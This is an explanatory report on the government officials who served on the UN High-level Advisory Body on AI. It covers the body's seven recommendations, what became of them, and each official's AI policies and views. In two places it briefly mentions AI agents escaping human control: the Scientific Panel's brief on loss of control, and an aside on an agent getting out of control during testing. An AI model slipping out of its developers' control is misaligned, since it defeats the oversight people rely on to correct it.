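# Government officials on the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024

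## What was the Advisory Body, which officials sat on it, and what did it recommend?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 people that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 to propose how countries should govern AI jointly. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 33 countries. Nine of them, the official members, held a post in a national government, parliament, court or regulator when the Advisory Body began. The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and its final report, with seven recommendations, on 19 September 2024. Governments have since carried out two of the seven in roughly the form it proposed. They set up a scientific panel on AI, which began work in 2026, and a recurring UN meeting on AI governance, which first took place in Geneva in July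 2026.

Several of the nine officials had worked on AI laws or run national AI strategies. Any influence of those policies on the UN proposals is hard to trace, because members spoke for themselves and not for their governments, and proposals in the final report are not attributed to individual members.

### Mandate and selection

The plan for such a body dates from the Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation. By 2023 the complaint behind it was that a small group of mostly rich countries was writing the international rules. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mainly rich economies) and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The Body's two rapporteurs,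 who were responsible for its reports, later called it the "first genuinely global effort to govern AI" in a Philstar op-ed (2024). That description is generous, because UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, already had a recommendation on AI ethics from 2021, and the Advisory Body could only advise.

Under its terms of reference, which the final report reprints as an annex, the Body had 38 members plus a "member Secretary". Guterres chose them from nominations by UN Member States and from a public call for candidates, seeking balance in gender, age, region and expertise. The Body had two co-chairs and an executive committee with places for every stakeholder group, presumably including at least one for someone from government. Donors funded the work, outside the UN's regular budget.

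The Body had to submit two reports to Guterres. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to set out options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI. These recommendations were optional, and the members decided against recommending an agency for the time being. The Body also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". This requirement conflicted with the option of proposing an agency, since an agency with real powers would have reduced those prerogatives.

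Competition for places was stiff. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports more than 2,000 nominations. The Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* slides, which share the final report's title, put the number of nominees from the August 2023 call at over 1,800, from 128 countries; the two figures may count different things. The launch list gives each member's post and, with one exception, a country, but not how each member came to join. This matters for the officials because a minister whom a government had put forward would have been in a different position from one who had answered a public call, even though both would have served in a personal capacity.

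Under that rule, members took part as individuals and did not bind their governments or employers. The final report's preface also describes a "majority consensus", meaning that members affirmed broad agreement with the findings but did not have to endorse every point. An official's name in the list of members therefore does not show that the official's government accepted a given recommendation, and it is only weak evidence that the official did.

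### The nine officials

These were their posts on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

| Member | Country | Post at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Carme Artigas (co-chair) | Spain | Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence |
| Omar Sultan Al Olama | United Arab Emirates | Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence |
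| Anna Christmann | Germany | Aerospace Coordinator of the Federal Government |
| Philip Thigo | Kenya | Adviser at the Government of Kenya |
| He Ruimin | Singapore | Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and Deputy Chief Digital Technology Officer |
| Estela Aranha | Brazil | Special Advisor to the Minister of Justice and Public Security |
| Haksoo Ko | South Korea | Chairman of the Personal Information Protection Commission |
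| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Saudi Arabia | Member of the Shura Council (the Saudi parliament); assistant professor of computer science |
| Jimena Viveros | Mexico | Chief of Staff and Head Legal Advisor to Justice Loretta Ortiz at the Supreme Court |

The officials differed in rank and in the kind of post they held. Al Olama was a minister, Ko ran a regulator, Thigo and Aranha were advisers, and Viveros worked for a judge. Christmann was also a member of the German parliament and had worked on its commission of inquiry into AI between 2018 and 2020, a connection to the subject that is not clear from her title.

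Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, had a serving official on the Body. Of the seven countries that had joined every initiative in the Body's sample (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), only Germany had one. Most of the officials therefore came from countries outside the core group in AI diplomacy, though generally not from the poorest ones. Singapore, South Korea and the two Gulf states all had money and AI programmes of their own.

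Other members had state ties without holding such a post. For example, the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the law professor Zhang Linghan as an expert on a committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo as a member of the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council.

Artigas left office in late December 2023, about two months after the Advisory Body's launch. The interim report appeared in her last month in government. She co-chaired the body as a former official during the 2024 consultations and the drafting of the final report, and the UN's later list of members describes her as a former Secretary of State.

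Her fellow co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet. The co-rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, who had been a Member of the European Parliament until 2019. None of the three was a serving official, so from January 2024 no co-chair or co-rapporteur held national office. The remaining eight officials served as ordinary members.

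### Amandeep Singh Gill

One more member, Amandeep Singh Gill, worked for the UN rather than a state. He was the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, and his office housed the Advisory Body's small secretariat. He is the only person on the launch list with no country beside his name, and he was evidently the "member Secretary" mentioned in the terms of reference.

Besides handling logistics, Gill's office surveyed experts on AI risk in May 2024 at the Body's request, and it drew up the list of invitees from its own contacts and those of the members. It received 348 responses from 68 countries; 71% of respondents were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. No other member had a staff producing evidence for the report, so Gill had opportunities to influence it that the nine national officials lacked, whether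 or not he used them.

Gill joined India's diplomatic service in 1992 and worked on disarmament and strategic technologies, according to Zee News' *Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill appointed as UN chief's Envoy on Technology*. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He wrote his doctorate at King's College London on nuclear learning in multilateral forums. In 2018 and 2019 he ran the secretariat of an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation, then led a research collaboration on digital health and AI in Geneva until Guterres appointed him envoy in June 2022.

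Since 1 January 2025 he has headed the new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the office's *Who we are*. He still held the post in September 2026.

### From the first meeting to the final report

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after Guterres announced their names. They met in person in New York on 7–8 December and published the interim report, which set out principles and functions for AI governance, later that month. They met in person again in Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28–29 May. Between these meetings, they held more than a hundred virtual discussions.

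The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI spent most of the spring of 2024 on consultation. Its *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) reports that more than 2,000 people took part, and that over 150 organisations and 100 individuals sent in more than 250 written submissions. Over 500 participants joined 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects such as children, agriculture, standards, and peace and security. Several of the outside engagements took place in the official members' home countries: a consultation in Berlin in February, a G20 digital economy meeting in Brazil in April, an AI assembly in Riyadh and a governance session in Seoul in May. The published list gives dates and places but no names, so it doesn't show whether Christmann, Aranha, Al-Abdulkarim or Ko was involved in any of them.

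The final report took less than three months to draft and came out on 19 September 2024. Three days later, world leaders adopted a UN agreement on digital technology that determined which of the report's ideas went forward.

### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body recommended:

1. An independent international scientific panel on AI, whose experts would serve as unpaid individuals and publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, along with shorter reports.
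2. A policy dialogue, at which governments and others would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings to compare their approaches and, if they wished, share information about serious AI incidents.
3. An AI standards exchange, in which standards organisations, companies and civil society would keep a common register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, which would train public officials and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power, data and sandboxes (supervised settings for trying out an AI system).
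5. A global fund for AI, with public and private contributions, to help countries that cannot afford computing power, data sets and testing tools of their own.
6. A global AI data framework, with shared definitions and principles for the data that developers use to train AI, and model agreements for exchanging it across borders.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six and coordinate the UN's work on AI.

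"I fully support these recommendations", Guterres said in remarks that the United Nations published that September. On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, governments adopted by consensus the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology. The compact makes firm commitments to a scientific panel and a dialogue, but uses much softer language on the other recommendations.

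### The Panel and the Dialogue

The General Assembly created both bodies in one resolution, 79/325 of 26 August 2025. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation, and the Panel clearly resembles what the Advisory Body recommended. In February 2026 the Assembly voted to appoint the Panel's 40 members, for terms ending in February 2029. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

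Guterres had picked the Advisory Body's members himself, whereas the Scientific Panel's members needed a vote of governments. That vote should make it harder for states to dismiss the Panel's findings, but it also gives them more influence over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, raises this worry in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political pressure, and Oweke thinks institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority and decline.

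The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, covering seven domains that range from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security and human rights. The accompanying summary's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also said that policymakers need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may come too late. In September it published its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing human control of AI agents, as announced in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). An annual report with occasional briefs on new risks is close to what the Advisory Body had in mind.

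The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society attended. Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as the priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Gill's office shares the secretariat with UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. The next session is set for New York in May 2027, when the Panel's first full annual report should be ready to inform it. The ten-month gap is longer than the Advisory Body wanted, as it called for two meetings a year, but the Pan­el and the Dialogue are still linked as it proposed, with scientists reporting and governments discussing.

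### The UN office

Recommendation 7 was implemented in altered form. In the Compact, governments asked Guterres to propose an office "building on and incorporating" the Tech Envoy's office. This led to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill leads. Its remit is wider than AI because it is also responsible for the Compact as a whole. The Advisory Body had wanted something light that drew on existing UN staff, and expanding an existing office fits that fairly well.

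Gill belonged to the group that recommended an AI office and now runs the resulting office. This is not improper on its face, and governments made the decision. But of the ten national and international officials on the Body, Gill has the most visible institutional stake in any of the seven recommendations.

### The fund, the network, standards and data

Governments asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, taking into account the Advisory Body's proposal for a pooled, independently managed fund. The request did not itself create or finance such a fund. During the same summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training, but that was the company's own programme.

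Some later UN work resembles the capacity network. In September 2026 Gill's office launched a guided online method for governments writing a national AI strategy, with Lesotho as the first country to use it, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' programme for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The method helps ministries but does not give researchers in Lesotho computing power, which was a large part of the network's purpose. Two months later, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies offer countries a basic level of computing through shared regional pools of AI chips, much like what the Advisory Body had wanted its fund to pay for.

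The Compact did less for the standards exchange and the data framework. Governments used it to call on standards organisations to work together on compatible AI standards, and to encourage richer and poorer countries to cooperate on representative, high-quality data sets. The Advisory Body conceded in its slides that the passages on data "need to be worked on", and its slide of key next steps for the following year covers only the Panel, the Dialogue and funding for capacity-building. It is harder to establish what has happened since to the exchange and the framework than to the Panel, and some work on them may have been done.

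The review of the Global Digital Compact, due in 2027, is another chance to take up the recommendations. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that a little-noticed procedural decision about the review's scope could determine much of what the UN does on AI.

### The call for a global framework

By late 2026, Guterres was asking for more than the seven recommendations contain. On 23 November, at the close of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, reports a slightly weaker request, that states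 begin discussions on a framework.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Advisory Body had relied on shared evidence and voluntary exchange, and had left monitoring and verification to a possible future agency. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the work of getting governments to agree on such a framework will fall to his successor.

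## What were the policies and views of the officials who worked on AI law and rights?

Five of the nine officials had worked mainly on law and rights. Carme Artigas led the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, and Estela Aranha sat on the commission that drafted Brazil's AI bill. Haksoo Ko ran South Korea's data protection regulator, and Jimena Viveros specialised in autonomous weapons and international law. Anna Christmann had worked on AI in the German parliament before joining the economics ministry, which wanted lighter rules for AI developers. Artigas and Aranha have argued their views publicly at some length, but the evidence on the other three mostly concerns their posts and the institutions they worked for.

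### Carme Artigas (Spain)

Before joining the government, Artigas co-founded Synergic Partners, a data company that Telefónica bought in 2015. She became Spain's first Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence in January 2020, according to her South Summit speaker biography, *Carme Artigas*.

Spain published its national AI strategy that December, with €600 million of public money over three years for research, skills, data, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in companies and public services. The Charter of Digital Rights, a statement of principles with no legal force of its own, followed in July 2021. Under its section on AI, algorithms should not discriminate and people may ask for human review of automated decisions. In November 2023 the government created the legal basis for a sandbox, where companies could try out the EU's planned rules for high-risk AI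 before they became law.

Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, in the second half of 2023. Artigas therefore had to broker a common position among the governments and then negotiate the AI Act with the European Parliament on their behalf. The two sides reached a political agreement late on 8 December. That was also the second day of the Advisory Body's first in-person meeting, in New York, so Artigas, its co-chair, must have missed at least part of the meeting. South Summit credits her with leading both the negotiations and the "approval" of the Act, but formal approval came in 2024, after she had left office.

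### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Developers may sell systems for these uses if they manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The main duty for limited-risk systems is openness, so a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine. The Act leaves the remaining systems largely unregulated.

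This scheme had a gap because a large language model has no single use to classify. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on such models and that the Council and Parliament added one. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

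The rules take effect in stages, and the EU changed several dates in 2026. This is the timetable according to the European Parliament and the European Commission:

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules; enforcement begins |
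| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were not ready. Companies that follow the official standards are legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026.

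In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act over-regulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes only give Brussels more time. The delay also hurts people the high-risk rules are meant to protect, since a job applicant whom a CV-sorting program rejects in early 2027 will not yet be covered. The chapter on general-purpose models, a late addition that governments fought over until the last weeks, is already in force, but the core of the original proposal is not.

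### Artigas on a pause and an agency

In an interview for UN News' *The UN’s role in setting international rules on AI* on 28 December 2023, her last day in office, Artigas said that asking for a pause in innovation was "a little bit naive". She wanted research to go faster so that people could find solutions. She dismissed the idea of robots killing everyone and said the "real existential risk" was that people would go mad because they could no longer believe what they saw, heard or read.

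Not everyone on the Body shared this view of the danger. One member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the best-known call for a pause, in March 2023. Artigas's argument depends on the assumption that faster research produces safeguards at least as quickly as new risks. The Scientific Panel's July 2026 warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities is evidence against that assumption, but it does not show that a pause would have worked.

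She argued for UN involvement because discussions had so far happened within a few companies and governments, all in the Global North, and she believed only the UN could bring everyone else in. She also wanted wider access to data, computing power and digital skills. A week earlier, she and several co-authors had proposed five principles for global AI governance in an article listed on Project Syndicate's *Carme Artigas* page.

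By May 2024 Artigas had a more definite institutional plan. "I don't think there is room for an agency", she said in an interview carried by Notícias ao Minuto under the title *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July*. She proposed a small coordination office and a global fund for capacity-building to narrow the gap between North and South. She made these proposals before the Body's last in-person meeting, in Singapore, and both are among the seven recommendations. But she was speaking as co-chair and often said "we", so she may have been reporting the group's existing position.

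At a conference that November, she explained why she didn't want a new international agency for AI (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international*). She said treaties and organisations already deal with much of the field. For example, the Geneva Convention applies to AI in defence, and the World Intellectual Property Organization handles intellectual property. She added that a new agency would mean a huge reorganisation.

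This works best where AI is a new tool in an established field, and less well for general-purpose models, whose risks do not fall under any one existing body. The EU addressed this problem by giving supervision of these models to a new AI Office inside the Commission, under the law that Artigas negotiated. The UN has no equivalent. The EU could give its office legal powers over companies, but a UN agency with such powers would need a treaty, which could take years to agree if governments wanted one at all.

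Artigas has since become a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where she studies AI and geopolitics, and at ADIA Lab in the United Arab Emirates, where she works on AI ethics. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact rather than the Body's final report, although South Summit states that the UN General Assembly adopted the report.

### Anna Christmann (Germany)

Christmann had been a Green member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, since 2017, and was her group's spokesperson on innovation and technology policy until 2021. She was also the Greens' lead member, or *Obfrau*, on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into AI, where 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts studied the effects of AI on the economy and society and recommended policies. The title is easy to mistranslate, and her United Nations biography wrongly lists her as the commission's chairwoman. Daniela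 Kolbe, a Social Democrat, chaired it.

The UN listed only her aerospace role, but she was also the Commissioner for Startups and the Digital Economy at the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action. That post brought her much closer to the dispute over the AI Act.

In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish standard descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, not in the underlying technology, so the law should regulate uses. They also feared that binding rules would burden Europe's few competitors to the American companies, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

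The main objection was that a small company building on someone else's model cannot inspect or repair it. If the law covered only uses, that company would be legally responsible for faults that only the developer could fix. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the December agreement included them, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. The three governments' idea survived in a weaker form, as a code of practice under the law. The Commission presents the code as a practical way for developers to comply.

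For several weeks, two members of the Advisory Body held office in governments that were bargaining with each other over how to regulate the most advanced AI. Christmann's ministry helped set Germany's position, but it is not clear whether she agreed with it or what she wanted from the UN. As commissioner for start-ups, she would have heard complaints about regulatory costs, but also from start-ups that depended on other companies' models and stood to gain from rules for the developers. Her party left the federal government in May 2025.

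### Estela Aranha (Brazil)

Aranha is a lawyer who had led the Brazilian Bar Association's work on data protection. Throughout 2022 she served on a commission of jurists that the Senate appointed to draft an AI law, according to *Estela Aranha*, her biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced the resulting text as bill 2338/2023.

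Her job changed while the Advisory Body was at work. She began as special adviser to the justice minister, and one hearing transcript from the Senado Federal, the Brazilian Senate, gives her field as digital rights. By 11 June 2024, the speaker list in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) described her only as a lawyer and member of the UN body. By December she was a special adviser in the Presidency. She therefore seems to have been outside government, like Artigas, when drafting of the final report began.

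### Brazil's AI bill

Like the EU Act, the bill bans some uses and puts extra duties on high-risk ones, including an impact assessment. It puts more emphasis than the Act on the rights of people affected by AI systems, such as the right to an explanation and to contest a decision. Paula Guedes, who represented a coalition of digital rights groups at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2024, called the bill both risk-based and rights-based. A coordinating authority would work with each sector's existing regulators. Companies would assess their own systems first, and the authorities would check afterwards.

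The Senado Federal transcript also records complaints that the bill was getting weaker. Guedes blamed lobbying by large technology companies and industry. Renan Kalil, a labour prosecutor, objected that the latest version had dropped mandatory human review of automated decisions about workers. The change matters to drivers and couriers because the apps they work for can suspend them without explanation.

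The Senate passed the bill that month. In the Chamber of Deputies, a special committee held 12 hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The government added a companion bill to create a national AI oversight system. An opinion piece in Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that a law meant to give companies certainty could create uncertainty if the Chamber left it unchanged. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

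### Aranha's testimony

Aranha also spoke at the December 2024 hearing, where she began by attacking "technodeterminism", the belief that technology develops by itself and society can only adapt. She said today's AI exists because a few companies had gathered enough data, money and computing power to build it, and that they designed it to suit themselves. She gave the example of American farmers who cannot switch AI suppliers because their current supplier holds their farm data. She argued that society should decide what it wants AI for and put the technology under some form of democratic oversight.

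Her other argument was about how institutions make decisions. Traditionally, whether people can get credit depends on whether they pay their bills, so they know how to change the result. A statistical system may refuse someone credit because of their neighbourhood. Deleting race from the data does not solve this, because the postcode and other markers stand in for it. Applicants also cannot simply go elsewhere, because lenders across Brazil rely on the same credit bureaus, so an error in one file follows a person from one lender to the next.

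Aranha considered this shift from causation to correlation a central threat to human rights. She believed that people needed, at minimum, procedural rights, including the right to an explanation and the right to contest a decision. She told the senators that the Advisory Body had discussed AI's main effects on society in depth, so she may well have made the same argument there.

Aranha partly acknowledged a difficulty with the remedy. Courts test whether someone did something, and she said she did not know what due process would look like when a decision rests on a correlation. An applicant who learns that their postcode counted against them has an explanation but still can do little about it. Lenders and insurers sorted people by group long before modern AI, which weakens the claim that the problem is new but not the case for rights against it. Some of her technical remarks now look outdated,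 such as her statement that generative AI cannot reason, but her legal argument does not depend on them.

In 2025 President Lula appointed Aranha to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which has become an important source of binding rules on AI while the AI bill is pending. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that companies face a general regulatory vacuum but strict demands from the court for the 2026 elections.

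### Haksoo Ko (South Korea)

Ko is a lawyer and economist with two degrees from Columbia University. He was a law professor at Seoul National University until 2022, when he became chairman of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. The United Nations credits him with directing the country's strategy for AI data.

The commission set out its approach in August 2023, two months before the Advisory Body began. AI developers train models on huge collections of text and images, which contain personal information about people who never agreed to this use. Asking each of them for consent is impractical, but exempting AI from the law would leave them unprotected. Ko's commission chose to keep the existing law and explain how it applies at each stage, from planning and collecting data to training a model and offering a service. A company unsure about a new product could ask for a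 review in advance and agree on safeguards with the commission, and it would not face penalties for that product if it kept to them.

Under guidance from July 2024, developers may use, without consent, personal information that is already public on the internet if they have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and do not override the rights of the people concerned. The last condition leaves a lot to judgement. The guidance gives developers more freedom than a consent rule would, and people may not find out that a company has used their data until after training.

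The commission also enforced the law against foreign companies. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the commission raised concerns about how the company handled personal data. Downloads resumed in April.

National regulators have limited authority over models trained abroad, so they have a practical reason to cooperate. In September 2025 Ko's commission hosted the Global Privacy Assembly, the annual meeting of data protection authorities, in Seoul. His term as chairman ended the following month.

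### Jimena Viveros (Mexico)

Viveros's post at Mexico's Supreme Court had the least to do with AI policy. She had earlier held senior jobs in the security and finance ministries and the body that administers the federal courts. Her link to AI policy came from her international law work at the International Criminal Court, at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and with the UN mission that verified the disarmament of Colombia's FARC guerrillas.

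When she joined the Advisory Body, she was finishing a doctoral thesis at the University of Cologne on AI, autonomous weapons and the law of international peace and security. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether a machine can apply these rules, and whether the commander, the manufacturer or nobody is responsible when it fails.

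According to the United Nations, her thesis makes concrete proposals for global governance in this field. That suggests she took a different view from Artigas, who thought the Geneva Convention made anything new for AI in defence unnecessary. Guterres supported new rules, and in July 2023 he called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control. Existing European and UN law on AI did not provide binding rules for military AI, since the EU AI Act exempts military systems and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is not binding.

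Viveros has continued to work on the subject as a member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an expert group that the Dutch government started in 2023.

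## What were the policies and views of the officials who worked on national AI strategy?

The other four officials, from the UAE, Singapore, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, worked mainly on getting AI built and used in their countries. None of these countries had a general AI law when the Advisory Body began. Their governments relied on investment, training, existing laws and voluntary guidance.

### Omar Sultan Al Olama (United Arab Emirates)

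Al Olama became the world's first AI minister in 2017. In TIME's 2023 interview *Omar Al Olama*, he said someone had to look at AI across the whole government and coordinate its different bodies. He compared AI to energy, saying that nobody needed an energy ministry when people burned wood and coal, but every government created one once supply became vital.

The UAE announced its first AI strategy the same year, and in 2019 the cabinet adopted a longer one that runs to 2031. Its eight objectives include attracting talent, supplying data and infrastructure, using AI in public services and regulating it effectively. Also in 2019, the government opened a Regulations Lab to grant temporary licences for technologies that current law does not cover, so that officials can watch a trial before they write permanent rules. Al Olama wanted companies from anywhere to test AI in the UAE under supervision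 and offered to share the findings with other countries.

### Al Olama on regulating uses

At a conference in Dubai two weeks before the Advisory Body's launch, Al Olama called the global discussion on AI governance a "non-starter". "You cannot govern AI", he said, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. He thought governments could govern its use cases instead. That November he told Al-Monitor that regulating everything with the word AI in it was like trying to "boil the ocean".

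His reasoning, he told TIME, was that AI is not one technology. A self-driving car has little in common with a large language model, and the same system can help one country and hurt another. Self-driving vehicles would suit the UAE, which has new roads, but a country with a million truck drivers and older roads has more to lose. A country with an upcoming election should worry first about misinformation.

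Regulating AI by its use works well for cars, loans and medical devices, which regulators already know how to supervise. It works less well for general-purpose models, an issue in the dispute over the EU AI Act, because companies that use these models often cannot fix them. Some dangers also arise before anyone has chosen a use, for example if an AI agent gets out of control while its developer is still testing it.

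Al Olama called for a global treaty that included everyone, and for a body like the UN in which Chinese, American and Emirati scientists would keep track of the state of research. He told TIME that he had once believed the UAE could manage AI by itself, but was now "100% certain that you cannot govern this technology on an island". He was glad that the EU, China and the United States were trying different approaches, because nobody would get it right the first time, but he warned that "creating silos" was "asking for trouble". A global treaty would be compatible with different national approaches if it left most regulation to individual countries, but he didn't explain what the treaty should contain.

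When Omar Al Olama joined the Advisory Body, he said his selection reflected the UAE's leading position in AI, according to The National's *UAE minister Omar Al Olama to serve on UN's high-level AI Advisory* (2023). That is an odd way to describe an appointment in a personal capacity, but Thigo and the Saudi press used similar language.

### Al Olama's Geneva speech

Al Olama was still minister when he spoke at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026. He said AI had to be accessible to "the many ... not just the few" to keep it from becoming tyrannical, The National reported. He wanted technological infrastructure spread throughout the world and an independent judiciary "to ensure that institutions like the UN can shape the future of AI".

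In 2023 he worried mostly about fearful governments and countries acting alone. By 2026 he was more concerned about who has the technology. He was still optimistic and still supported common institutions, but the judiciary was a new idea, and much more ambitious than anything the Advisory Body recommended. It is unclear what such a court would rule on, or why the leading AI powers would accept its judgments.

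The UAE has capital to invest abroad, so it would benefit from the spread of infrastructure he called for. In November 2025 it announced a $1 billion programme for AI projects in Africa. The argument for wide access may still be right, and few other governments have offered to pay for access on that scale.

Critics of the UAE's approach focus on the state's own conduct. Human rights groups have long accused the government of spying on its critics, and the federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government data. Regulating how AI is used requires independent oversight, but in the UAE the state is the regulator as well as a major investor in AI and a major user of it. The government says it has always wanted rules that protect residents as well as innovation. The UAE recently became the first Arab state to ban children under 15 from social media. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute ranks it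 first in the world for AI adoption, though high adoption does not show that people can challenge the government's use of AI.

### He Ruimin (Singapore)

Singapore's first national AI strategy, from 2019, concentrated on a few projects such as automated border clearance. The second, from December 2023, was meant to reach the whole population. In *Putting Our Feet to The Fire* (2025), an interview for the public administration journal Ethos, the country's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, described the second strategy's goals as excellence and empowerment. He wanted Singapore to keep its strength in research, but also wanted citizens to use chatbots "with confidence and discernment" and small companies to use AI in their daily work.

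He also gave a technical reason for the change. One person with a laptop can build a program that recognises handwriting, but generative AI needs specialised chips, global data sets, companies that train models and others that build applications. Someone has to coordinate all this, and the benefits come late. He said that "nothing happens" with 80% of the ingredients in place, and then everything comes together.

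Meanwhile, he favoured small experiments. Security rules kept civil servants from using ChatGPT on the open internet, so a government team built Pair, with help from Microsoft and OpenAI, to give them secure access to it. He thought much larger gains would come once agencies redesigned their work around AI, and he wanted civil servants to learn the basics of technology just as they learn some economics.

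### Singapore's voluntary rules

Singapore has no law specifically about AI. Existing laws still apply, and since 2019 the Model AI Governance Framework has given companies voluntary guidance. Companies that follow it consider how likely and how severe a harm would be, then decide whether a person must approve each decision, a person should supervise the system and step in when needed, or the system can run on its own. A companion framework for generative AI followed in May 2024 and covers nine areas, including incident reporting, outside testing and the labelling of AI-made content. Singapore added a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

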